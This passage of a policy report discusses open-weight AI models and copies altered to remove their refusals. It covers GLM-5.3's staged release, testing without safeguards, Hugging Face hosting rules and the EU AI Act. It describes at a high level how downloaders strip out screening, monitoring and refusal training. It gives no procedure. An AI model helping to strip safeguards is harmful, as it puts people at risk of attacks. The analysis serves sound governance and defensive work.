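A policy based on marginal risk can also miss small increases that add up. If ten developers in turn each release a slightly better model, and each release adds five successful attacks, each developer can correctly describe its own contribution as small, even though together they add 50. A regulator that compares each model only with the one before it would never find a reason to act, so it also needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before the first release.

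### What open weights and altered copies are good for

Nearly all the research on inverse alignment depends on open weights. Researchers couldn't have compared aligned models with their base models, replaced activations partway through a reply or tested defences against fine-tuning just by exchanging text with a company's server. Casper and colleagues give the further example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

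People who run a model themselves also have more control over it. Vonk, who usually argues for doing so, notes that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. A hospital or law firm can use one without sending confidential documents to another company. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone app that helps East African farmers diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Mozilla also puts the best open model only three points behind the best closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price, and this competition benefits customers of both.

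Most of these uses don't require removing a model's refusals, so the case for altered copies is narrower. Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", and added that this doesn't mean people will use the result for harm. An ordinary model may refuse to help a security team test its own network, because the request looks the same as an attacker's. Z.ai made a related argument for releasing GLM-5.3. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving them to a few makers of closed models.

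Experts disagree about whether these benefits justify unrestricted sharing. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Woodward also considers unrestricted models effective tools for defenders, while Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that their benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make one form of removal possible, wants a middle way that lets users customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

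Removing only some of a model's refusals seems feasible for security work. A security team needs a model that will discuss exploits, but it doesn't need one that will also help with nerve agents or child abuse. Current methods for removing refusals mostly don't make that distinction, because the same change tends to weaken refusals of many kinds.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b directly measured what matters for an open release, which is how capable an altered copy is compared with models people could already get. If such a test finds little danger in the altered copy, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model's refusals are permanent.

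The result is still an estimate, because a developer might put too little effort into training the altered copy, and outsiders with more time might elicit more capability from the model. A developer also has a reason to prefer a reassuring result, so the test would be more convincing if an outside body did the training or could see the settings and results.

Information about GLM-5.3 was published in a less useful order in 2026. Before the release, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests and described its safeguards. Baptista and Chen list systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and fine-tuning can undo the training. Anthropic published its test of the model without safeguards about a month after the weights were due to come out,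 and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after that model's release. Such tests warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but they come too late to affect the release of the model tested.

Before testing a model for release, a developer needs to commit to what it will do if the result is bad. It could keep the weights closed, train a new model on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge, or delay release until defenders are prepared for the model's misuse. Without such a commitment, the test has no effect on the decision to release.

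### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers or to selected partners, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues value this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans, which does no good once the weights are published.

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, and that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. It then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use their most capable hacking models, with no planned end to the restriction.

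Two weeks can be enough to find an obvious bypass or an urgent bug, but it is a short time for defenders to use the model to find software flaws, get maintainers to fix them and wait for users to install the updates. It is also much shorter than the four to five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Partners who can only send requests to Z.ai's servers can test the safeguards there, but not what happens after somebody removes them. Some partners would need the weights or a fine-tuning service to test that.

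A longer delay also makes legitimate users wait, and a competitor may release something similar first. Z.ai's announced plan set a date, but a developer could instead tie the delay to a result, for example by waiting until maintainers have fixed the serious flaws that partners found.

### What can hosting sites do?

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker observes that a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily fall under this rule, because its creator may not have designed it for any of these purposes. In early October 2026, the site removed one altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. Other altered models by the same creator remained available, including a second version of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting conditions. Hugging Face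 didn't explain why it treated them differently.

A rule based on a model's purpose is easy to evade, since a creator can delete the word "offensive" from the description and upload the same file. But a rule against every model that answers harmful requests would be too broad. Base models often answer them, and researchers and companies need base models. The rule would also cover models that lost their refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning.

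The site could adopt a narrower rule and restrict a model only if it rarely refuses harmful requests and belongs to a family that independent tests have found dangerous in some field. An altered copy of a small model from 2023 could then stay up, while an altered GLM-5.3 might be available only to verified security researchers. The site would need to run a refusal test only on uploads from a short list of families, which is far less work than testing every upload.

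If the main site removes an altered model, people can still share it elsewhere or make another. But in the worked example, 27 of the 46 additional attacks resulted from easy access to altered copies. A hosting rule would prevent some of those 27, but none of the 19 that resulted from the release itself.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets looser requirements for open models than for closed ones, up to a certain level of risk. The provider of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives these duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider still has to follow a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

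The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Whether or not they publish the weights, providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't explicitly require testing with the safeguards removed, but a provider that tests an open-weight model only with them in place can hardly claim to have assessed the risk of releasing it.

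The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model can withdraw only its own copy.

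The Act applies much less to people who modify models. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less. At equal prices for computing, the $1,200 that Vonk reports for GLM-5.3 would exceed the threshold only if the original had cost less than $3,600 to train. The threshold spares small companies that adapt models for ordinary work from duties meant for large developers. But because it is based on computing and not on the effect on safety, it also spares anyone who removes a model's refusals and shares the result.

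Other laws still apply to what people do with the copy. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in every EU country, whether or not the attacker uses an AI model. A company that builds a modified model into a product for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, takes on legal duties for that product.

The United States has not banned open weights. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A national ban would have limited reach because the most capable open models come from China and their weights are already on computers around the world.
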